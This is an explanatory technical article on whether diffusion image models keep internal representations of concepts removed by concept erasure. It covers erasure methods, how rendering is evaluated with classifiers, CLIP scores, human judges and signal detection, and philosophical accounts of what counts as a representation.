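# Whether image models retain internal representations of concepts they can no longer render

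## How image generators make pictures and come to fail at a concept

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns to render a great many concepts by training on a very large collection of captioned pictures. A concept is a kind of thing, an individual or a style that a picture can show, such as "church" or "Van Gogh's style", and to render a concept is to produce a picture in which a viewer can recognise it. Models sometimes lose the ability to render a concept by accident. People also sometimes remove this ability on purpose, for copyright or safety reasons, by changing a trained model so that it no longer renders a chosen concept, which is called concept erasure.

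Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022, usually draws a recognisable church when prompted for one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods of erasing concepts from the model, using churches, nine other kinds of object and three painting styles. They then gave the altered models the ordinary prompt for the missing concept. A classifier found the concept in 0 to 4.4% of the pictures, depending on the method, when averaged over concepts. An altered model prompted for the erased concept typically still produces a clean, coherent picture, but of something else.

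That outcome is hard to interpret because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture for a meaningless string of letters, such as "asdf hjasfk". A picture that shows no church is therefore consistent with two very different states of the network. The weights may no longer hold anything about churches, or they may hold nearly everything they held before, but the word "church" no longer leads to it. The question is whether the model still has a representation of the concept, meaning a pattern in its weights or activity that carries information about the concept and that the network can use.

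### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing noise step by step. Training goes the other way, from pictures to noise. An encoder network first shrinks a training picture to a smaller array of numbers, $z_0$, and all the later work happens on arrays of this size. The training program then picks a step number $t$ between 1 and $T$, draws an array of random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

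$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The designers choose the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. They fall from 1 at step 0 to nearly 0 at step $T$, so that $z_t$ is almost the clean picture at small $t$ and almost pure noise at the end. The denoiser, the network inside the model that predicts the noise, receives $z_t$, the step number and the caption, and has to work out which noise went in. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, give the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, in its usual form:

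$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\bigr\|^2, \qquad \text{where } \hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise and $\hat\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction of it. The denoiser is the function $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes all its weights. Its inputs are the noisy array $z_t$, the step number $t$, and $c$, the array of numbers that a text encoder (a separate language network) produces from the caption. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pictures, captions, noise arrays and steps.

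This formula has no term for concepts. The network's weights come to encode what churches look like only because this helps it predict the noise added to pictures captioned "a church". Nobody assigns the concept a place in the weights, so an engineer cannot simply look up whether it is still there.

To make a new picture, the model begins with an array of pure noise, $z_T$, the starting noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it. Putting that prediction into the mixing formula and solving for $z_0$ gives a rough estimate of the clean picture:

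$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\right)$$

The estimate is poor at first, so the sampling program mixes it with the predicted noise again, at the slightly lower noise level of step $t-1$, and repeats the procedure, often for about 50 steps. A decoder network then enlarges the last array into a full picture. In its standard setting, the DDIM sampler adds no new randomness along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different church.

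The prompt influences the denoiser through text conditioning. In Stable Diffusion, this happens in cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes as the place where words get their visual meaning. Two weight matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn $c_i$, the text encoder's output for each word or word fragment, into a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. Each region of the partly denoised image supplies a query. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the region.

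Guidance then amplifies the effect of the prompt. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without any text, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The guidance scale $w$ is greater than 1; a typical value is 7.5. The term outside the bracket leads towards plausible pictures whatever the prompt, and the bracket adds the influence of the words. Altered models probably still produce clean pictures largely because the term outside the bracket leads to a plausible picture even if the bracket stops pointing towards churches.

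Before diffusion models, the leading type of image generator was the generative adversarial network. In this type, a generator turns a random array into a picture in a single pass, and trains against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Many of these networks take no text, so a lost concept is a kind of thing that appears in none of the generator's pictures.

Unified models use one network to interpret and generate images, often by processing text and pieces of images as a single sequence. The two abilities may then depend on the same weights, and an experimenter can test whether a model that loses one keeps the other.

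### Where a concept could be stored

An image generator turns the word "church" into a picture of a church using a text encoder, layers that join text to image, and the rest of the denoiser. Each of these parts can fail while the others stay intact.

The text encoder gives the cleanest case because researchers can alter it without changing the rest of the model. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 using four pictures of the target concept. After they erased "Eiffel Tower", the prompt produced a different tower. The denoiser had the same weights as when it drew the Eiffel Tower, so it retained whatever information it had about the building.

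In Stable Diffusion 1.4, cross-attention matrices join the text encoder to the image network. Newer models have an even narrower connection, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and Infinity, which builds a picture by predicting it at one scale after another. In all three, the text signal has to pass through a small layer between the text encoder and the image network. Kumar and colleagues replaced this layer with one that splits the signal into many separate features, and disabled those belonging to the unwanted concept. They left the weights of the large image network unchanged.

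The denoiser's other weights don't receive the text directly. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word was present, while self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. They also retrained the cross-attention weights and the other weights separately to remove Van Gogh's style. Retraining cross-attention removed the style when the prompt named Van Gogh and barely affected other artists' styles, whereas retraining the other weights also removed aspects of his style from pictures in many other artists' styles.

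Both observations suggest that much of what the model stores about a visual concept sits outside the text route. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the second kind of retraining may have a wide effect because the weights it changes serve many styles, so changing them for one style harms similar styles.

### Ways of failing

Most of the evidence on lost concepts comes from deliberate erasure, because the experimenter knows which concept should be missing and still has the model from before the change.

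Later training can unintentionally overwrite a concept. If someone trains a general model further on portraits alone, the weights that helped it draw churches shift to serve portraits, and the new training includes no churches to correct the shift. Training a model on its own output can also erode a concept, but more slowly. Each new version learns from pictures that the previous version made, so each round provides fewer good examples of any concept that those pictures show rarely or badly.

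Compression makes a model smaller by deleting weights (pruning) or by storing them with less precision. It doesn't target particular concepts unless it is designed to. ConceptPrune, for example, is an erasure method that removes selected neurons without retraining. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) traces ConceptPrune to the observation that some neurons specialise in particular concepts. If that is right, ordinary pruning could remove a concept by accident.

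Erasing too many concepts damages a model's image generation in general. In work on concept editing, Gandikota and colleagues removed growing numbers of artists from one model and measured FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures for which lower is better. The unedited model scored 14.49, and the model without 100 artists scored 15.09. With 500 artists removed, the score rose to 72.40, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. If a model that damaged failed to draw a church, the failure would be little evidence of a problem specific to churches.

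Some models could never render the concept in the first place. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested the unedited Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognised only 15.6% of its "cassette player" pictures, against 99.6% for "French horn". Fuchi and Takagi noticed that their unedited model drew Tokyo Tower in the wrong shape and got R2D2 wrong too, and concluded that the original model's pictures are a poor standard of correctness. This also matters for retention, because a model cannot retain a concept it never had, and a test that appears to detect one after erasure is detecting something else.

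### How erasure works

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. It keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, and retrains a second copy towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

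This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. The bracketed term is what the word "church" added to the prediction before the updates. After 1,000 small updates, the word instead moves the prediction away from churches with strength $\eta$. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u changes only the other weights.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues derive the target from the broader aim of making a picture less probable the more strongly the original model would associate it with the concept. This aim applies whatever the prompt. But the left side of the formula contains only the prediction made with the concept's name, so the prediction made without text has no target. ESD-u may still change that prediction, because the same weights produce both, though the training does not measure whether it does.

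ESD-u erased some objects much more thoroughly than others. The share of pictures that the classifier recognised fell from 78.4% to 9.6% for the tench, a freshwater fish, and from 99.6% to 0.4% for the French horn. For the church it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the crosses tended to vanish while the building stayed. The average over ten objects after erasure was 12.6%. Lu and colleagues later reported 1.0% for the same method on a slightly different list, so the strength of an erasure depends on the set-up as well as the method.

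Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without retraining. It computes new cross-attention matrices $W$ in one calculation, by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in E}\left\|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\right\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\left\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\right\|^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ is the set to preserve. The left-hand sum gives each erased name $c_i$ the keys and values that originally belonged to another phrase $c_i^*$, so that an artist's name, for example, has the effect of the word "art". The right-hand sum preserves the keys and values of the names in $P$. The edit takes less than a minute and leaves every weight outside these matrices unchanged.

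ESD and UCE both date from 2023 but are still common baselines, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests against both. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes the approach many methods share as forcing the output for the concept's prompt to approximate the output for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo". Xiang and colleagues argue that most methods only cut the link from text to image. That is a fair description of what the training targets specify, but retraining can change more than its target, so any claim about what is left in the weights needs separate evidence.

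Gradient ascent goes after the pictures more directly. It runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights so that the noise-prediction loss on the concept rises. STEREO works in two stages: it searches for other inputs that still bring the concept out, and then retrains the model against those as well. Lu and colleagues measured what these methods cost, using the ordinary prompts:

| Method | How it removes the concept | Erased concept recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
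|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Recalculates cross-attention keys and values | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | Retrains cross-attention | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Retrains the denoiser's other weights | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the concept | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | Retrains against searched-out inputs | 0.0% | 52.8% |

The five erasure methods suppress the target concept about equally well but differ far more in how much they damage the model's other pictures. Lu and colleagues think this difference reflects two mechanisms. In *avoidance*, the model steers away from a concept it still holds, while in *removal*, pictures of the concept become improbable whatever the guidance. They place UCE and both forms of ESD nearer to avoidance, partly because those models often rendered the concept again when it was elicited by means other than an ordinary prompt. They place gradient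 ascent nearer to removal. STEREO is harder to classify because it withstood some of their tests and failed others.

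## Judging whether a picture shows the concept

The recognition rates in the table above partly reflect choices that Lu and colleagues made before any model drew anything: which prompts to use, which starting noises to draw, and what would count as a church. Written out in full, the rendering rate is an average over all of these:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{z_T}\bigl[J(x)\bigr]$$

Here $p$ is a prompt from some chosen set, $z_T$ is the starting noise, and $x$ is the picture the model makes from them. $J(x)$ is 1 if the judge, a person or a program, accepts the picture as showing the concept, and 0 otherwise. A model fails to render a concept when $r$ is no higher than the rate at which the same judge accepts pictures unrelated to the concept. That baseline is rarely zero, and it can be high when the judge is a person who has just been told what to look for.

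### Prompts and sample size

Many tests of erasure use a short prompt containing the concept's name. Methods such as ESD train on the name alone, so their erasure should work best on these prompts. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compared erased models on the ordinary prompt and on rephrased ones, and many of the models still rendered the concept when the prompt was rephrased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested six erasure methods on about 5,000 prompts, with four pictures for each. All six failed when the concept appeared in a compositional prompt, one that combines it with an attribute or another object. After a method had erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts using a narrower term such as "car" usually still produced the narrower concept. A model that almost never renders a concept on one set of prompts can therefore still render it often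 on another set with the same meaning.

The number of pictures matters too. Suppose that an altered model draws 50 pictures from the prompt "a church" and none of them shows a church. If the pictures are independent and the true rate is $r$, the chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-r)^{50}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the 50 failures leave reasonably plausible, the 95% upper bound:

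$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The model might therefore still draw a church in nearly 6% of its pictures. If none of $n$ pictures shows a church, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so it takes 500 pictures to lower it to 0.6% and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A model that draws a church once in a hundred attempts has about a 60% chance of drawing none in 50. A rate of 1% may be low enough for most commercial purposes, but when the question is whether the weights still hold anything about churches, a model that draws a good one every hundredth time is very different from one that never does.

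The calculation also assumes that 50 pictures amount to 50 separate pieces of evidence. Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which makes them worth less. If an experimenter uses $m$ pictures per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two pictures from the same prompt, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

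With five prompts, ten pictures for each and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 pictures carry about as much information as 13 or 14 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 6% to about 20%. The 0.3 is only an illustration. An experimenter who sees no successes can't estimate the correlation from those pictures, which is a reason to spread a fixed number of pictures over many prompts.

Averaging over concepts hides differences between them. The early ESD-u average over ten objects was 12.6%, but the church was at 54.2% and the other nine averaged about 8%.

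### Starting noise and rare concepts

A model can also fail because the random starting noise is unsuitable, and some of the best evidence for this comes from models that had not been altered to forget anything. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used each category's name as the prompt and checked the pictures with a classifier. They then ranked the categories by how often their names occurred in the captions of LAION-2B, the web collection used to train the model. The classifier recognised most pictures of common things, but only about half of those in the rarest quarter of categories.

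Samuel and colleagues found this puzzling because many of the rare categories had appeared thousands of times in training, which should be enough to learn what a pay phone looks like. They considered two explanations. Training on common concepts might have erased the rare ones from the weights, in which case little could bring them back. Or the model might still be able to draw the rare concepts, but only from some starting noises. Training pairs a common concept with so many noise arrays that the denoiser learns to produce it from almost any of them. It pairs a rare concept with only a small part of that range, so on this view most random starts fall outside the part where the prompt works.

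To test the second explanation they left all the weights alone and searched for better noise. Their method, SeedSelect, typically uses three to five reference photographs of the concept. It draws a picture from a random $z_T$, measures how far the picture is from the photographs, and adjusts $z_T$ to reduce

$$L = \lambda\,\bigl\|\mu_v - v^G\bigr\| + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\bigl(z^i, z_0^G\bigr)$$

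In the left-hand term, $v^G$ is an outside image network's description of the generated picture, and $\mu_v$ is the average description of the $k$ photographs. The right-hand term compares the generated picture's array $z_0^G$ with the encoded photographs $z^i$, number by number, using the mean squared difference $d$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The program calculates how a small change in each number of $z_T$ would change $L$, adjusts $z_T$ slightly to reduce $L$, and repeats. This takes one to four minutes per picture on a fast graphics processor.

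SeedSelect gave the highest recognition rates among the methods compared, on ImageNet and on two collections of fine-grained natural categories, one of birds and one of species in general. Picture quality hardly changed. FID, which measures distance from real pictures, was 6.5, compared with 6.4 for the unaided model and 10.2 for a model retrained on the categories.

It is less clear whether this shows that the model had the concept all along. The weights did not change, so whatever they contributed was already there. But the starting noise in Stable Diffusion consists of 16,384 numbers, and a search that adjusts all of them using real photographs as a guide can put a lot of information about pay phones into the noise. A powerful enough search can produce a recognisable picture even from an untrained network. This worry would be serious for a category that the model never draws, but it is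 mild for one that the model draws correctly half the time anyway, since the ordinary pictures already show that it has the concept.

Later work on starting noise divides in roughly the same way. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) found that whether an altered noise array is usable depends heavily on its norm, or overall length. An array of 16,384 independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length very close to $\sqrt{16384}=128$. The average of two such arrays has a length of only about 91, and the denoiser's training included hardly anything like it. Using paths between noise arrays that keep the norm in its usual range made rare concepts easier to generate.

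*All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) focused on random noises that happen to be reliable for prompts combining several things. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) distinguished seed optimisation, which modifies the noise, from seed selection, which picks good noises from a large random pool. Its method selects seeds in the early denoising steps, using the attention that links words to parts of the picture, and needs no extra data.

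Selection is much easier to interpret than optimisation. Choosing the best of 1,000 random noise arrays adds at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, bits of outside information, which is far too little to describe a church. If one of the arrays produces a clear church, nearly all the detail came from the model and from luck, and a judge can estimate the contribution of luck by running the same selection with a model that lacks the concept. However, selection does not measure the ordinary rendering rate. A success after trying 1,000 arrays is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, so an experimenter who reports one should also report how many arrays they tried.

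### People, classifiers and similarity scores

Rendering a concept means making a picture in which a viewer can recognise it, so people are in a sense the standard for checking every other judge. They can recognise a clumsy or unusual church and notice when a picture has a steeple but no building under it. But people are slow. Lu and colleagues generated over 100,000 pictures for their comparison, and one person spending five seconds on each would need about 140 hours.

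Most studies therefore use an image classifier to judge most of the pictures. An ImageNet classifier sorts each picture into one of 1,000 categories, and the picture counts as a success if that category is correct. Samuel and colleagues chose a classifier trained on a balanced set of photographs, so that it wouldn't share the generator's bias towards common things, and added human raters as a check. They also judged the pictures with a different network from the one that had guided the search, because a search that optimises one network's score may find a picture that scores well on that network but that other networks and people wouldn't recognise as the concept.

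A classifier makes its own mistakes, and for common concepts one can roughly correct for them. If it recognises a fraction $s$ of the pictures that do show the concept, and wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of those that don't, the measured rate $m$ and the true rate $r$ are related by

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

The ImageNet classifier that Samuel and colleagues used is 88.2% accurate on real photographs. If $s$ equals that accuracy and $f$ is close to zero, the 50% rate they measured for rare categories would correspond to a true rate of about 57%. This assumes that the classifier does as well on generated pictures of rare things as on photographs in general, which is doubtful.

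The value of $f$ matters for erased concepts because their measured rates are near zero. If a classifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of unrelated pictures, a measured rate of 0.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1%, and the uncertainty in the two figures is easily large enough that the true rate could be zero. The classifier must also choose one of 1,000 categories, so it may label a picture of a church behind a row of parked cars "car". A church without its cross may or may not count. ESD-u often produces churches without crosses, and someone who thinks a church needs a cross would have scored it well below the classifier's 54.2%.

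A third way to judge a picture is with a similarity score, usually from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for pictures, trained so that their outputs for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, usually multiplied by 100. It needs no fixed list of categories, so it works for "Van Gogh's style" as easily as for "church". But no particular score means that the concept is absent.

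The scores that Lu and colleagues give for pictures made after erasure, with the ordinary prompt, show how misleading this can be:

| Method | CLIP similarity to the erased concept | Classifier recognises the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6% |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4% |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 3.6% |
| ESD-u | 20.9 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 0.0% |

CLIP scores and the classifier give the same ranking of the seven methods that Lu and colleagues tested, except for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent has the highest CLIP score, which makes it the worst at erasing by that measure, but it is one of the best by the classifier's results. Task Vector has the next highest CLIP score, 23.1. It subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the concept would produce.

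The way the pictures change during erasure may explain the disagreement. When Lu and colleagues followed the erasure of Van Gogh's style in stages, gradient ascent and Task Vector degraded the concept continuously, while the two forms of ESD switched fairly abruptly to a variety of other pictures. A half-ruined church might keep the grey stone, upright shape and sky of a church picture, so CLIP might still score it as close to the word "church" long after the classifier has stopped recognising it. A clean picture of a living room would score lower. This is a guess. Another possibility is that CLIP gives unreliable scores to badly damaged pictures, whatever they show.

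Comparing each picture with many texts would help tell the two possibilities apart. If a damaged picture scores 24 for both "church" and "bicycle", the similarity has nothing to do with churches. But if it scores 24 for "church" and 17 for every other text, some of the concept has survived in the picture, even if no viewer would name it. That would be evidence about the model's representation, but the picture would still not count as a rendering of the concept.

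### Concepts that models draw too seldom

All of these judges need the experimenter to name the concept in advance. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to find failures without naming concepts first. They call a concept a blindspot if it is present in the training data but absent or misrepresented in the model's pictures.

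They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and generated a counterpart to each by giving its caption to four models trained on that collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and passed its output through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses that output as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000. Each entry, found in training without human help, served as a concept. Some correspond to objects and others to things like the shadow under an animal.

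For each concept $k$, the comparison uses the average activation $\bar a_k$ in the real pictures and $\bar a'_k$ in the generated ones:

$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar a'_k-\bar a_k)}}$$

A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed when $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated when it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average activation, not a ratio such as "nine times rarer". Activations can't be negative, so by this formula a concept that occurs in 1% of real pictures would need an activation of about 220 in each of them for its complete disappearance to count as suppression. The published values presumably involve some rescaling that the formula omits.

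Suppression was the more common error in all four models. They suppressed bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, among other concepts, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared too often. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82 between their $\delta$ values, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Kandinsky was the only model that didn't draw pans properly. Since the models shared at least part of their training data, a difference like this must come from the architecture, the training procedure or the choice of data.

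Rare concepts had the largest discrepancies, which agrees with what Samuel and colleagues found by a quite different method. Further training on human preferences between pictures brought Stable Diffusion 1.5 closer to the real pictures. Such training isn't meant to teach a model what new objects look like, so the result suggests that part of the shortfall lay in how readily the model drew certain things.

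There are two reasons for caution about the suppressed concepts. First, captions leave out much of what their photographs show. The caption "our garden in June" gives a model no information about a bird feeder in the picture. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the differences to such captions. When they described the suppressed concepts directly in prompts, they generally got only hints of them, which makes a real inability more likely in those cases. Second, the comparison again relies on a network, DINOv2, and misses any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. The 10,000 pictures also contain few examples of the rarest things.

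### Seeing what isn't there

Besides missing concepts, judges also find ones that are absent, and people do this easily. Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful thing, often a face, in a pattern that does not depict it, such as a cloud or the front of a car.

In *Seeing Jesus in Toast*, Liu and colleagues (2014) produced pareidolia in the laboratory. They told participants that half of the noisy pictures they would see contained a face. Some of the early pictures did, but the later ones were only noise. Participants still reported a face in 34% of the noise-only pictures, and when the instructions mentioned letters instead, they reported a letter in 38%. Brain scans showed that the right fusiform face area, which responds strongly to real faces, responded more strongly when participants reported a face than when they didn't. The reports therefore seem to have been more than guesses made to comply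 with the instructions.

Someone evaluating an erased model is in a similar position. The evaluator knows that the missing concept is a church, has probably just seen some good pictures of churches from the original model, and now looks at blurred vertical shapes. A 34% acceptance rate in that setting would be no evidence that the model can draw a church.

If the picture doesn't contain the shape, the shape must come from the viewer, and Gosselin and Schyns (2003) found a way to make it visible. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, they showed each of three observers 20,000 pictures of random noise and said that half contained the letter S. None did. They then averaged the noise in the pictures that an observer had accepted, and subtracted the average of the rejected ones:

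$$C = \overline{N}_{\text{yes}} - \overline{N}_{\text{no}}$$

$C$ showed a blurred S. If the observer had answered at random, the noise would have cancelled, leaving a uniform grey with some speckle.

A simple explanation is that the observer compares each noise picture $N$ with an internal template $T$ and accepts it when the overlap $T \cdot N$ exceeds some threshold. By chance, some pictures contain slightly more S-like dark patches than others. The accepted pictures therefore resemble the template slightly more than the rejected ones do, and so does their average. The leftover speckle in that average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but each picture carries so little trace of the shape that it takes thousands of trials for the template to become visible.

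The averaged image is evidence about the observer's representation of an S, or at least the part the observer used in this task. It is not evidence about the noise generator, which had no representation of anything. Similarly, when people find churches in an altered model's ambiguous pictures, their answers reflect both what the model put into the pictures and the viewers' own representations of a church. Examining the accepted pictures more closely can't separate the two. That requires showing viewers pictures that the experimenter knows contain no church.

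Face detectors can also find faces in objects, though not in the same pattern as people. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), by Hamilton and colleagues, collected about 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see faces and tested face detectors on them. A detector trained on human faces found far fewer of these illusory faces than people did. Detectors also trained on animal faces came closer, and Hamilton and colleagues think the need to spot animals may partly explain why people see faces so readily. So a human panel and an automatic detector could disagree about a doubtful picture because they tend to falsely recognize different things, even if neither is more accurate.

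*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) added controls to this kind of test, using 4,536 of the same photographs. A vision model is shown either the face-like region or one of three control regions from the same photograph that lack the face-like arrangement, and must choose among five categories such as human, animal and cartoon. The main analyses use regions that people read as something other than a human face, so that an answer of "human" can't simply be agreement with people. Photographs of real faces show how often the model answers "human" when that is correct. If the model chooses "human" as often for the controls as for the face-like region, the arrangement of eyes and mouth did not affect its answer. This method would also work for an altered model's pictures that may or may not show a church. Scrambling each picture keeps the stone colour and the sky but destroys the building,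 so a judge who still sees a church is responding to something other than the building's structure.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory offers a standard way to correct for a judge who is too ready to accept. Suppose that a person looks at a shuffled mixture of pictures. Some come from the altered model under test, and the others from a control model that never learned about churches. Accepting a picture from the altered model counts as a hit, and accepting one from the control as a false alarm. The theory assumes that each picture gives the judge some amount of evidence for a church, that this evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and that the judge accepts every picture above some criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

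$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of hits and $F$ is the proportion of false alarms. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)=0$.

If the judge accepts 60% of the altered model's pictures and 10% of the control's, then

$$d' = z(0.6)-z(0.1) \approx 0.25-(-1.28) \approx 1.5$$

which is a clear difference. If the judge accepts the same 60% but also 50% of the control's pictures, $d'$ falls to $0.25-0$, or about 0.25, and the two models' pictures look nearly alike. A study that reported only "people recognised a church in 60% of the pictures" would give the same figure in both cases. With 50 pictures from each model, the difference between 60% and 50% is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. An experimenter would need about 190 from each before a gap of that size passed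 the usual 5% test.

A change in the criterion, by contrast, moves hits and false alarms in the same direction. If someone encourages the judge with 60% hits and 10% false alarms to accept anything remotely church-like, and sensitivity stays at 1.5, the rates might rise to 81% hits and 26% false alarms. The recognition rate has then gone up by a third, although the pictures haven't changed. A long dispute over patients with blindsight involves the same distinction between seeing better and being readier to answer yes.

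But $d'$ can mislead for image models because it assumes two equal bell curves. An altered model may draw an unmistakable church in one picture out of 50 and nothing like a church in the rest. If a lenient judge accepts 10% of churchless pictures, the hit rate is 11.8% and $d'$ is about 0.1, which looks like failure. If a strict judge accepts only 0.1% of churchless pictures but still accepts the unmistakable church, the hit rate is 2.1% and $d'$ is about 1.1. When success is rare but clear, an experimenter should use a strict criterion and many pictures, and show the pictures that passed alongside the best ones from the control.

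## What it means for a model to retain a representation

With a strict judge, a control model and enough pictures, an experimenter can establish that an altered model no longer renders churches. Whether the model has kept the concept is harder to settle, partly because "the concept is still there" can mean at least five things:

- Information: a probe could read from the network's activity whether a church is involved.
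- Use: the network's own later computation depends on that information.
- Elicitation: some input, however odd, leads the model to a picture of a church.
- Recognition: the model can tell pictures of churches from other pictures.
- Savings: the model would relearn churches with less training than it would need to learn them for the first time.

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, so a test of one is not automatically a test of the rest.

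### Information and use

Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". In that sense every network has representations, so asking whether one survives would be pointless. Cognitive scientists use the word more narrowly. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that they posit entities inside a system that stand for other things, often outside it, to explain how the system accomplishes a task.

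What makes an internal state stand for churches? One long tradition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes, starts from information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On the simplest version of this view, a network represents churches if its activity carries information about them, and a probe can test that directly. Let $Z$ record whether an input shows a church, and let $h$ be the network's activity. Then

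$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before seeing the activity, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $L$ is the probe's average loss on new inputs, measured in bits. If half the pictures show churches, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about churches. A probe that does badly shows very little, because the formula gives only a lower limit and a better probe might succeed.

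This view counts too much as retention, because information about a concept can be present even where nothing has learned the concept. The pixels of a church photograph contain the information that it shows a church, and a network with random weights passes much of that information on. UCE is a clearer example. It recalculates the cross-attention matrices but leaves the text encoder unchanged, so a probe on the encoder's output could still separate "church" from whatever phrase the edit substituted for it. But in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the denoiser receives the words only through the edited matrices, which discard most of the difference, so little of the later computation uses it.

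Harding therefore adds two conditions. The system must use the information to perform a task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent, meaning that it can lead the rest of the network to treat an input as having a property it lacks. She offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers disagree about the details. To test for use, she proposes intervening on the activity so that it carries less information about the property but is otherwise unchanged, then checking whether the output gets worse.

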